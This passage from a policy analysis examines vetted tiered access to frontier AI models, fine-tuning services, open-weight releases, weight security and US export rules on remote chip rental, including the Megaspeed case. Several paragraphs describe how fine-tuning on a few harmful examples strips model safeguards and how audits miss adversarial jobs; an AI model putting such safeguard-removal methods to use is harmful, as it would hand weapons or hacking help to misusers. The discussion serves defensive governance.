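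The arrangement lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that ["no such permission is required or granted"] (*Scoop*, 2026). The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of model releases and makes government testing voluntary.

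The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had effectively forced the newest models from OpenAI's main rival off the market. A company in OpenAI's position may reasonably treat a government request as a requirement.

The screening had little legal structure compared with validated end-user status. Section 748.15 specifies what an applicant must show and which departments vote, and BIS publishes the names of approved companies. A firm left off OpenAI's list had no comparable procedure. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

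Government involvement has since continued on a smaller scale. US officials help review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access, and in August Anthropic said it was building its life sciences programme with the government. Reviewing a few applicants for the riskiest work makes better use of officials' time than approving every user of a general model. Intelligence agencies may also know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out.

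### A request from a small virology group

Suppose a professor at a small Portuguese university leads two postdoctoral researchers and four doctoral students. The group wants a model without biology safeguards to design viral shells that carry gene therapies into cells. This use is plausible, since in Anthropic's tests Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of such a shell. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

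If the group were buying a controlled fermenter, a licensing officer would probably be satisfied with these documents:

- the university's registration and a letter from an official with authority to sign for it
- the grant award, which describes the project and names the funder
- the biosafety committee's approval, which lists the viruses and the containment level of the laboratory
- a list of the people who will use the equipment
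- a signed end-use statement, with a promise not to transfer the fermenter

Most of the same papers would support an application to OpenAI. The group might still struggle to meet the rest of the contract's terms. The professor may be the only person available to watch for insider threats, and would then be monitoring close colleagues. OpenAI also requires the customer to cover third parties' claims if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. It exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to this, but a small private university would have to accept an open-ended risk for one laboratory.

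The list of users would soon be out of date. If doctoral students stay four years and postdoctoral researchers two, about two of the group's six junior members leave each year. Unlike the fermenter, a password or access key can leave with them. Anthropic's cyber programme limits this risk by requiring organisations to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. A biology programme could use the same rule and ask the university to close a leaver's account on the day the contract ends.

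Credential sharing is harder to prevent. A student may lend a login to a visitor or leave a session open on the laboratory's computer. Hardware security keys make remote sharing difficult, and unusual hours or volumes of use might reveal it, but neither safeguard would necessarily expose a colleague using the account at the next desk. OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule depends on the professor's honesty, and a professor who reports the problem risks losing access for the whole group. OpenAI could reduce the temptation to stay silent by promising not to suspend a group that promptly reports a minor lapse.

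The greatest uncertainty is what happens when the project changes. Suppose that after a year the group starts to study how changes to the shell let a virus infect new tissues. The professor may see this as the same project, while a biosecurity reviewer may see it as a new and riskier one. OpenAI's requirement to report material changes should cover it, but only if someone recognises the change as material. The university's own biosafety review would be a better trigger. The developer could tie access to a particular protocol and require the group to submit any amendment before using the model for the new work. A yearly renewal, as at the NIH, would catch some unreported changes. But work done entirely on a computer may never reach a biosafety committee, so the developer would still need to monitor use.

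### Who benefits from tiers

Tiers are valuable mainly because a developer that cannot distinguish between users has to choose one setting for all of them. Blocking dangerous topics also shuts out people who patch software and develop medicines, while unlocking everything gives criminals the same help. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers did parts of their work around ten times faster with Mythos 5, but in August biologists outside the access programme were still limited to the company's weaker Opus models.

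The objection to vetting is that it favours large institutions, especially American ones. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first to get Mythos Preview, and other organisations spent two months lobbying for it, as Axios reported. A big company can satisfy part of the evidence test for Red Team Access with documents it already has, such as an annual report or a security certificate. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Validated end-user status has a similar bias, since most holders have been large manufacturers with the resources to complete the paperwork.

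Anthropic has answered part of this objection. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable because the access helps firms break into computer systems.

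The advantage for American institutions is harder to remove. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to explain its most sensitive testing to an American company and accept a review involving the US government. It may decide not to apply, even though its systems need testing as much as an American operator's. Developers could accept a review by the applicant's own government for part of the evidence, as export authorities accept end-user certificates from foreign governments. A Portuguese biosafety authority, for example, is better placed than an American company to judge whether a Portuguese laboratory is what it claims to be, though the US government would probably still want a say over the highest tier.

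## Fine-tuning services and the release of model weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a researcher the day it learns of misuse. But some customers want more than an account. The Portuguese virologists might want a model trained on their own measurements of viral shells, or a copy to run inside the university because their data may not leave it. Giving a customer more of the model leaves the developer fewer chances to correct a mistake.

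| Arrangement | What the developer can still check | What it can still stop | What it must finish beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | The training data and the altered model | The training job and all later use | Screening the customer |
| A customer-specific model that only the provider can run | Requests and answers, unless the contract prevents it | All further use | Testing the altered model and agreeing what logs to keep |
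| Weights on the customer's premises | What the customer reports or an inspector sees | Updates and support | Classification, any licence, ownership and end-use checks, and a review of the site's security |
| Published weights | Public copies and reports of misuse | Only its own hosted version | All testing, and any filtering of the training data |

### Checks on a fine-tuning job

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. A Stanford HAI policy brief describes an early experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for $0.20 in fees, overrode many of the safeguards in an OpenAI model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken safeguards by accident. A customer whose altered model fails a safety test may therefore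 have done nothing wrong.

Fine-tuning can also add specialist ability. The winners of a US government contest in AI cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. An attacker would value the ability to find those flaws.

A provider can check the data before training, the model after training and the customer's use from then on. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, describes the first two checks. Software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much harmful content. After training, the software runs simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test of the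 finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark.

Neither company's list has a category for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts and might catch some weapons content, but a data set on handling a corrosive chemical would contain no hate, violence or obvious crime. To turn these tests into an end-use check, a provider would also have to look for controlled technical subjects and compare the data with the customer's stated purpose.

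Harmful jobs are also hard to recognise. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that, in more than 1,400 audits, an AI system for auditing fine-tuning jobs caught 56.2% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If 10 jobs in 10,000 were harmful, the system would catch about 6 and raise about 100 false alarms. Staff could review that many flagged jobs, since each comes with a data set to read, but about 4 harmful jobs would get through.

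The provider still has to monitor a fine-tuned model in use, as it does other hosted models, but it may have to adjust its monitoring tools first. A classifier that reads only requests and answers should work much as before, but a probe that reads the model's internal activity may not, because fine-tuning changes that activity.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will take no new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Thinking Machines, a US developer, is expanding its own service, Tinker, which lets customers train hosted models with their own data and training methods. The company acknowledges that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary API access, but considers it less risky than releasing weights because it can monitor customers and revoke their access.

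The fine-tuned model often belongs to one customer, although only the provider can run it. In one Microsoft service, customers can delete the model at any time but cannot download it. Microsoft keeps only the pass or fail result of its safety evaluation, so an investigator six months later would learn that the model had passed, but not how narrowly. A hosted model can expire, which gives the provider an advantage over a seller of pumps. Customers' versions of GPT-4.1, for example, will stop working when OpenAI retires the base model on 14 January 2027.

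### Fine-tuning as technical assistance

Export law controls technical assistance as well as goods. Under European rules, an engineer who travels abroad to get a customer's pumps running may need authorisation if the pumps are for a weapons programme, even if the engineer carries nothing on a control list.

The strictest US controls on services apply to weapons. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, a US company needs approval before it helps a foreign person design, produce or use a defence article, even if it draws only on public information. A US firm would therefore probably need approval to fine-tune an openly published model for a foreign missile maker using the maker's flight data, although the Export Administration Regulations do not cover the model and anyone may download it.

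A fine-tuning provider whose engineers select the data, adjust the training and test the results is doing a consultant's work. A provider whose customers upload files to an automated service is closer to a company that rents out machine tools, and it can argue that it gave no advice. That argument is weaker under section 744.6 of the EAR, which covers any support that a US person knows may help certain weapons programmes. A provider that holds the training examples and has inspected them with software will find it harder to claim that it did not know than a company that only rents out chips.

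Just Security observes that US export rules fit AI outputs badly because they focus on separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. Export law's provisions on technical assistance fit a continuing service best. The State Department usually approves such assistance through an agreement that names the parties, describes the work and sets an end date, and the parties need an amendment if the work changes substantially. A provider could write its fine-tuning contracts the same way, naming the project and the permitted kinds of data and requiring a new review if either changes. It would then have more control than a consultant, who cannot take back advice, because it could switch off the altered model.

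### Misuse after delivery

The provider loses that control once it installs the weights on the customer's machines. Hospitals, banks and government agencies may have good reasons to ask for this, such as confidential records or an unreliable internet connection.

Export law has several ways of dealing with misuse after a sale. Goods that leave the United States generally stay subject to the EAR, so a Portuguese buyer may need a BIS licence to resell them to a third country. The next buyer has to obey the same rules, even though it has no contract with the manufacturer. In an end-use undertaking, the first buyer also promises how it will use the goods, and the authorities can penalise a buyer who lied.

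Post-shipment visits check whether the buyer kept its promise. Under a policy BIS adopted in 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts trade with it. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

Unpublished weights come under the same re-export rules as other items subject to the EAR, and a developer can ask for the same undertaking. But a visit proves much less about weights than about physical goods. A missing pump is probably a sign of a violation, while finding the weights on the right server shows only that one copy is there. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A customer could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

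Inspectors could instead check access logs and network connections, and ask staff what they use the model for. These checks might expose a careless customer, but a dishonest one could show inspectors a compliant server while running a second copy of the model elsewhere.

Researchers are working on technical substitutes. Developers can mark a model's weights so that copies can be recognised, or work out from the weights which older model it came from. Tse and colleagues note that a determined user can defeat both methods, though the methods make anonymous misuse harder. They also help only if someone discovers the copy, which may never happen if it is on a closed military network.

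A developer might also tie a model to particular hardware, or keep some of its layers on its own server. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider hardware locks useful in niche cases at best. They also say nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

Once a developer has delivered a model, its main remaining leverage over the customer is the ability to refuse updates. Refusing updates for a model matters more than refusing spare parts for a pump, because a model falls behind its rivals within months. However, a model that could help make a weapon on the day of delivery can still do so years later. The safest course is to assume that the customer's copy will spread, and to deliver only models whose spread the developer could accept.

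Licence terms for published models are weaker still. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of 500 leading open models and found that 61.4% used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which do not restrict use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable-use rules.

Developers would struggle to enforce those licence terms even if they discovered a breach. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that such licences rely on copyright, which may not cover model weights. The restrictions can also disappear when someone uploads a modified version of the model. The same paper says companies are still likely to comply, because breaking the terms carries legal risk. The terms therefore restrain companies, which are the users developers worry about least.

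### Releasing weights to everyone

A developer that publishes weights has no customer to screen, so it has to assess the model on the assumption that anyone might download it. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test for the greatest capability a well-equipped user could get from the weights, and to set a lower danger threshold than they would for a hosted model.

Before releasing its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tested them alongside four outside organisations and trained versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already offered. Casper and colleagues knew of only one other leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

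In OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models all scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

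Both companies compared their models with what was already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded. The comparison is less reassuring over several releases, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if every release looks acceptable. To guard against this, developers could also compare each model with a fixed standard, such as whether it would meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon.

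Filtering dangerous material out of the training data prevents a model from learning some dangerous knowledge. Researchers have found that this withstands later tampering better than safeguards added after training, at least for broad scientific fields. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another filter, applied by OpenAI to gpt-oss, did not work. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, such as a scientific paper.

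The developers of Evo 2, a biological design tool, filtered some viruses out of its training data, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may restore harmful abilities in biology models filtered this way. Even without fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal activity could be used to predict a virus's virulence.

Staged release lets a developer screen users for a while. On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced that it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners got access first. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Tse and colleagues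 present the release as a good example, but three of their framework's eight contributors are from Z.AI.

Z.AI restricted access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks, giving defenders a head start before everyone got the same tool. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported on the *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. That delay is long enough to repair known flaws, but it cannot protect against flaws that programmers discover later.

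If someone else hosts the open model, there is a customer again. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users rely on a company that runs the model or rents them the chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Smaller models have no such chokepoint because they can run on a laptop.

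### The case for open weights

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test:

| Source | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
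| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, bases its general figure on an index that combines many tests. Hedlin (2026) reports the British estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on private tests, which suggests that public test scores overstate what open models can do, perhaps because developers train with the public tests in mind. On any of these measures, keeping weights closed delays the spread of a capability by months.

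Open models are also widely used. Casper and colleagues report that users download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site now hosts over 3 million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download the same file many times and also share it internally without further downloads.

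Supporters of open weights point out that outside researchers can examine the models, hospitals can keep records on their own machines, and communities can adapt the models to languages that big developers neglect. Nvidia, which sells chips that people use to run open models, endorsed them in July 2026 along with Microsoft, IBM and other companies (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*).

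A second argument is that restrictions would achieve little. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, and Hedlin warns that the United States could cede the field to China. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that making American models harder to use sends customers to Chinese alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from hosted models too, so restricting weights does not address the underlying weakness. Hosted models do share this weakness, but a provider can close the account of a customer who abuses fine-tuning, while nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy.

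According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks. Models have improved greatly since then. Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026 that the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, the only ones a developer cannot withdraw if the review comes too late. Just Security has proposed choosing the form of release according to each model's risk, which would leave most models open and reserve staged or hosted access for the few that could do serious harm.

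### Protecting weights from theft

Keeping model weights closed depends on preventing their theft. A pump manufacturer meets the security element of the European Commission's guidance with locked drawing stores, visitor passes and encrypted laptops. This element matters much more for an AI developer, because a thief who copies the weights gets the complete product and leaves the original in place.

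Developers now require stronger security for more capable models. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are large, these limits make them slow to steal. At 100 megabits per second, copying a terabyte would take about 22 hours, which gives staff time to notice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires stronger security for models that the company rates "High".

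These commitments have limits. Anthropic designed its 2025 standard mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded state programmes that target the company with new methods. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND set out five levels of security for weights, with the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach that level. Export controls are largely aimed at such states, so the gap is serious.

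The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the buildings and equipment that house it. The accompanying voluntary code of practice exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is openly available. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it also means that each strong open release can reduce the protection that signatories must give their closed models.

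A developer that installs weights at a customer's site has to protect them in a building it does not run. It should inspect the site before delivery and require the customer to apply the developer's own limits on access and outgoing data, and to report any suspected theft immediately. If the customer cannot meet those conditions, the developer can still offer a hosted model.

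## Renting out computing power

A customer that cannot get a developer's weights may try to train its own model, which can take hundreds or thousands of advanced chips. The United States has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. But until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Unlike a pump, a chip can be used from another country almost as well as from next door, so the company's engineers could log in from Shanghai, train a model on the rented machines and copy the result home.

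Since 2009, BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to users in places where sending the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

Chinese companies found it harder to buy advanced chips abroad than to rent computing power there. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even in most countries where other buyers needed none. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China. Such a company could not easily fill its own data centre in Malaysia with US chips, but it could rent computing power from a local company that owned them.

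### Attempts to close the gap

In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers adopt know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Providers would check customers that rented more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that rental allows finer control than a chip sale, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

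BIS's 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, which was apparently never enacted, included part of this idea. It would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own chips, because the duties applied to US providers and their resellers.

In May 2025 BIS warned that the catch-all controls could apply to AI training, and it gave companies that sell chips a list of red flags and checks. BIS advised them to find out who owns a new customer and when it was incorporated, particularly whether that was after the first chip controls of October 2022. It also advised them to ask whether the data centre has enough electricity, cooling and floor space for the chips ordered, because if it does not, the chips may be going somewhere else.

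These checks are useful against smuggling, but a real data centre with Chinese tenants would pass most of them. The catch-all controls would not have stopped it from serving those tenants either, unless the seller or operator knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell China certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. As one condition, the recipient had to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users who were located, or had an ultimate parent, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. For the next ten months, a data centre in China that bought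 chips under such a licence had to screen its remote users, while a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent more powerful chips to the same users without a licence.

BIS next confirmed, on 31 May 2026, that its restriction on Chinese-owned buyers still applied. Companies had been unsure whether the restriction lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) explained that the restriction predated that rule. Suppliers to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore still needed a licence.

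Under the same guidance, existing operators of "bona fide" data centres could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice if they otherwise complied with the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

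The new section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company needs a licence if it knows the chips are destined for a data centre that will give certain customers access to a significant volume of computing power. These customers are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case.

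A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power. Morrison Foerster list the items covered:

- advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, except high-bandwidth memory
- computers that contain such chips, in entry 4A090
- related products that BIS lists elsewhere, for instance because they use encryption
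- the software and technology associated with these items

A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own server. The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explain that companies may not rely on that exemption when they know of a prohibited end use.

"Knowledge" has its usual EAR meaning, so a chip seller probably has it if it has read in a rental company's business plan that the main customer will be a Shanghai AI developer. If the rental company instead signs that customer a year after delivery, the seller could not have known, and the duty falls on the data centre.

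BIS can regulate that later contract without treating rental as an export, because a change of end use within a foreign country already counts as a transfer. The owner, operator or other party making the change has to apply, even if it took no part in the original purchase. A data centre operator therefore has to check whether the end use has changed whenever a customer signs up, expands or changes owner.

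The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. In practice, an operator has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent. The operator also needs the same information from resellers about their tenants, because the rule covers indirect access.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security.

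Data centres that were already supplying covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS warns that those without one may face future export restrictions, which for a rental company could mean losing access to new chips.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. A US cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, although section 744.24 applies to both.

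### Counting to 12 million

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's specifications give the following results for 8-bit operations, without counting a shortcut for data that contains many zeros, which the EAR exclude:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, fastest version | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
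| B200, in an eight-chip server | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B200, in a GB200 rack of 72 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 |

A customer would pass the threshold with 95 eight-chip H100 servers or five GB200 racks. Both are small amounts for large AI developers, which use tens of thousands of chips or more.

An operator with several sites has to decide which chips to add together. Capacity counts jointly across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator might have these covered customers, with Johor and Batam linked and Frankfurt separate:

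| Site | Customer | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company | 300 H100 | 4,749,600 |
| Batam | Dubai subsidiary of the same company | 120 B200 | 4,320,000 |
| Frankfurt | German subsidiary of the same company | 250 H100 | 3,958,000 |
| Johor | Unrelated customer with a Beijing parent | 200 H100 | 3,166,400 |

The Shanghai company's subsidiaries have a combined 9,069,600 TPP at the two linked sites, which is below the threshold. Linking Frankfurt to them would raise the total to 13,027,600. An operator could therefore create a licence requirement by connecting its networks for purely technical reasons, so its engineers should tell the compliance staff before making the connection.

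It is less clear whether the unrelated customer's computing power counts towards the same total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each customer. But it also uses the plural "companies", which could mean a combined total, and Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider keeping capacity for these customers apart from the rest. If all covered customers at linked sites count together, the total is 12,236,000 and the operator needs a licence. Until BIS clarifies the point, it would be prudent to track both totals and act on the higher one.

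Rental has a clear advantage over a sale here because the operator can enforce the limit in software. It could set a shared cap of, say, 11 million TPP for all covered customers, and its systems would block any order that exceeded it. But the cap works only if the ownership records are accurate. If the operator does not know that the Dubai company belongs to the Shanghai group, the system will leave that company's 120 chips out of the total.

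### US data centres and hosted models

BIS describes the rule mainly as a control on overseas data centres, but once refers to data centres "wherever located". That wording probably does not cover a cluster in Virginia. Chips shipped from a US warehouse to Virginia have not been exported, and the EAR treats a transfer as "in-country" only if it happens within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States therefore appears to fall outside section 744.24.

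The lightest version of the control therefore applies to the sites where the government has most authority. US officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia or demand its records more easily than one abroad, but they would first need a reason to look. The existing controls still apply, including the ban on US persons knowingly supporting a weapons programme. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS go further. An operator with linked sites in Virginia and Frankfurt should ask BIS whether the Virginia chips count towards Frankfurt's total.

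It is less clear whether selling a model's answers through an API counts as renting out computing power. A tenant who rents a cluster chooses the software and decides what to train, while an API customer receives only the model's output and, in ordinary language, is not buying computing power. But the rule covers indirect access, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. A customer that pays for several hundred chips reserved to run one model is getting much of what the rule is meant to restrict.

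A reasonable working policy would treat the rule as covering reserved capacity but not ordinary API use, unless BIS says otherwise. Few ordinary API customers would reach the threshold anyway. If one H100 produced 1,000 tokens a second, 758 of them would produce about 65 billion tokens a day.

The question matters most to cloud companies that host openly published models for anyone who pays. Anthropic already refuses customers with majority Chinese ownership, whether or not the rule requires it.

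### What a provider can see

A compute provider can count a customer's chips and hours, and can also measure the electricity the chips draw, the traffic between them and the traffic to the outside world. It can often use these figures to distinguish training from serving a finished model. A large training run keeps many chips close to full power for weeks, with constant traffic between them and regular bursts to storage when the software saves a copy of the weights. A model that serves the public is busier when its users are awake and exchanges many small messages with them over the internet.

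The provider can also estimate the size of a training run:

training operations ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If 1,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 10²⁴ operations. That is 1% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold BIS once used for controlling model weights.

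The provider can't tell from these measurements what the model is learning. A model trained on viral genomes can produce much the same power and traffic readings as one trained on film reviews. Encryption may prevent the provider from reading the customer's files, and where the provider could copy them, doing so would usually breach the contract.

Weapons-related training may also be too small to stand out. The largest version of the biological design tool Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. That training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual approximation. A customer with 750 H100s, just under the November threshold, could complete it in about 87 days at 40% of peak speed. Training an existing model further on toxin data might take one server only a few days.

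A provider is therefore more likely to learn of a weapons project from its own staff than from its usage data. A support engineer may see file names in an error log, or a salesperson may hear who is paying for the work. The provider could also require large customers to describe each major training run in advance. A dishonest customer would lie, but the provider could compare the description with the run's size and timing, and would have grounds to end the contract if the description was false.

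The November rule mostly avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on what the customer uses the computing power for. A provider can count chips and investigate owners without looking at the workload. However, the rule treats a Chinese company training a weather model the same way as one training a model for military planners, at least until BIS reviews the licence application.

The exception for recommender systems is hard to apply because some Chinese companies that run large recommender systems, such as Alibaba, also train advanced language models, and the same chips can do both. A provider that relies on the exception should limit the permitted use by contract, give the customer a separate cluster and watch for weeks of training that a recommender would not need. It may still have to ask for access to the customer's job records, which the customer may refuse.

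### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it won a sought-after approval from Nvidia within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That is little time to trace a new company's owners and future customers. Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

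In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police then carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

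No charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore has separately been investigating Megaspeed and Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

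Megaspeed is suspected of two activities. The first is sending controlled chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, but this does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the second, selling Chinese companies remote access to chips abroad. This was generally legal before 19 November.

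Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says that Huang has had no role in the company since August 2025 (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). In December 2025, the company stated that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia considered the diversion claims investigated and debunked.

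The Malaysian ministry contradicted part of this account. It said in November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported their chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The US investigation also remains open, although the inspections may have found nothing.

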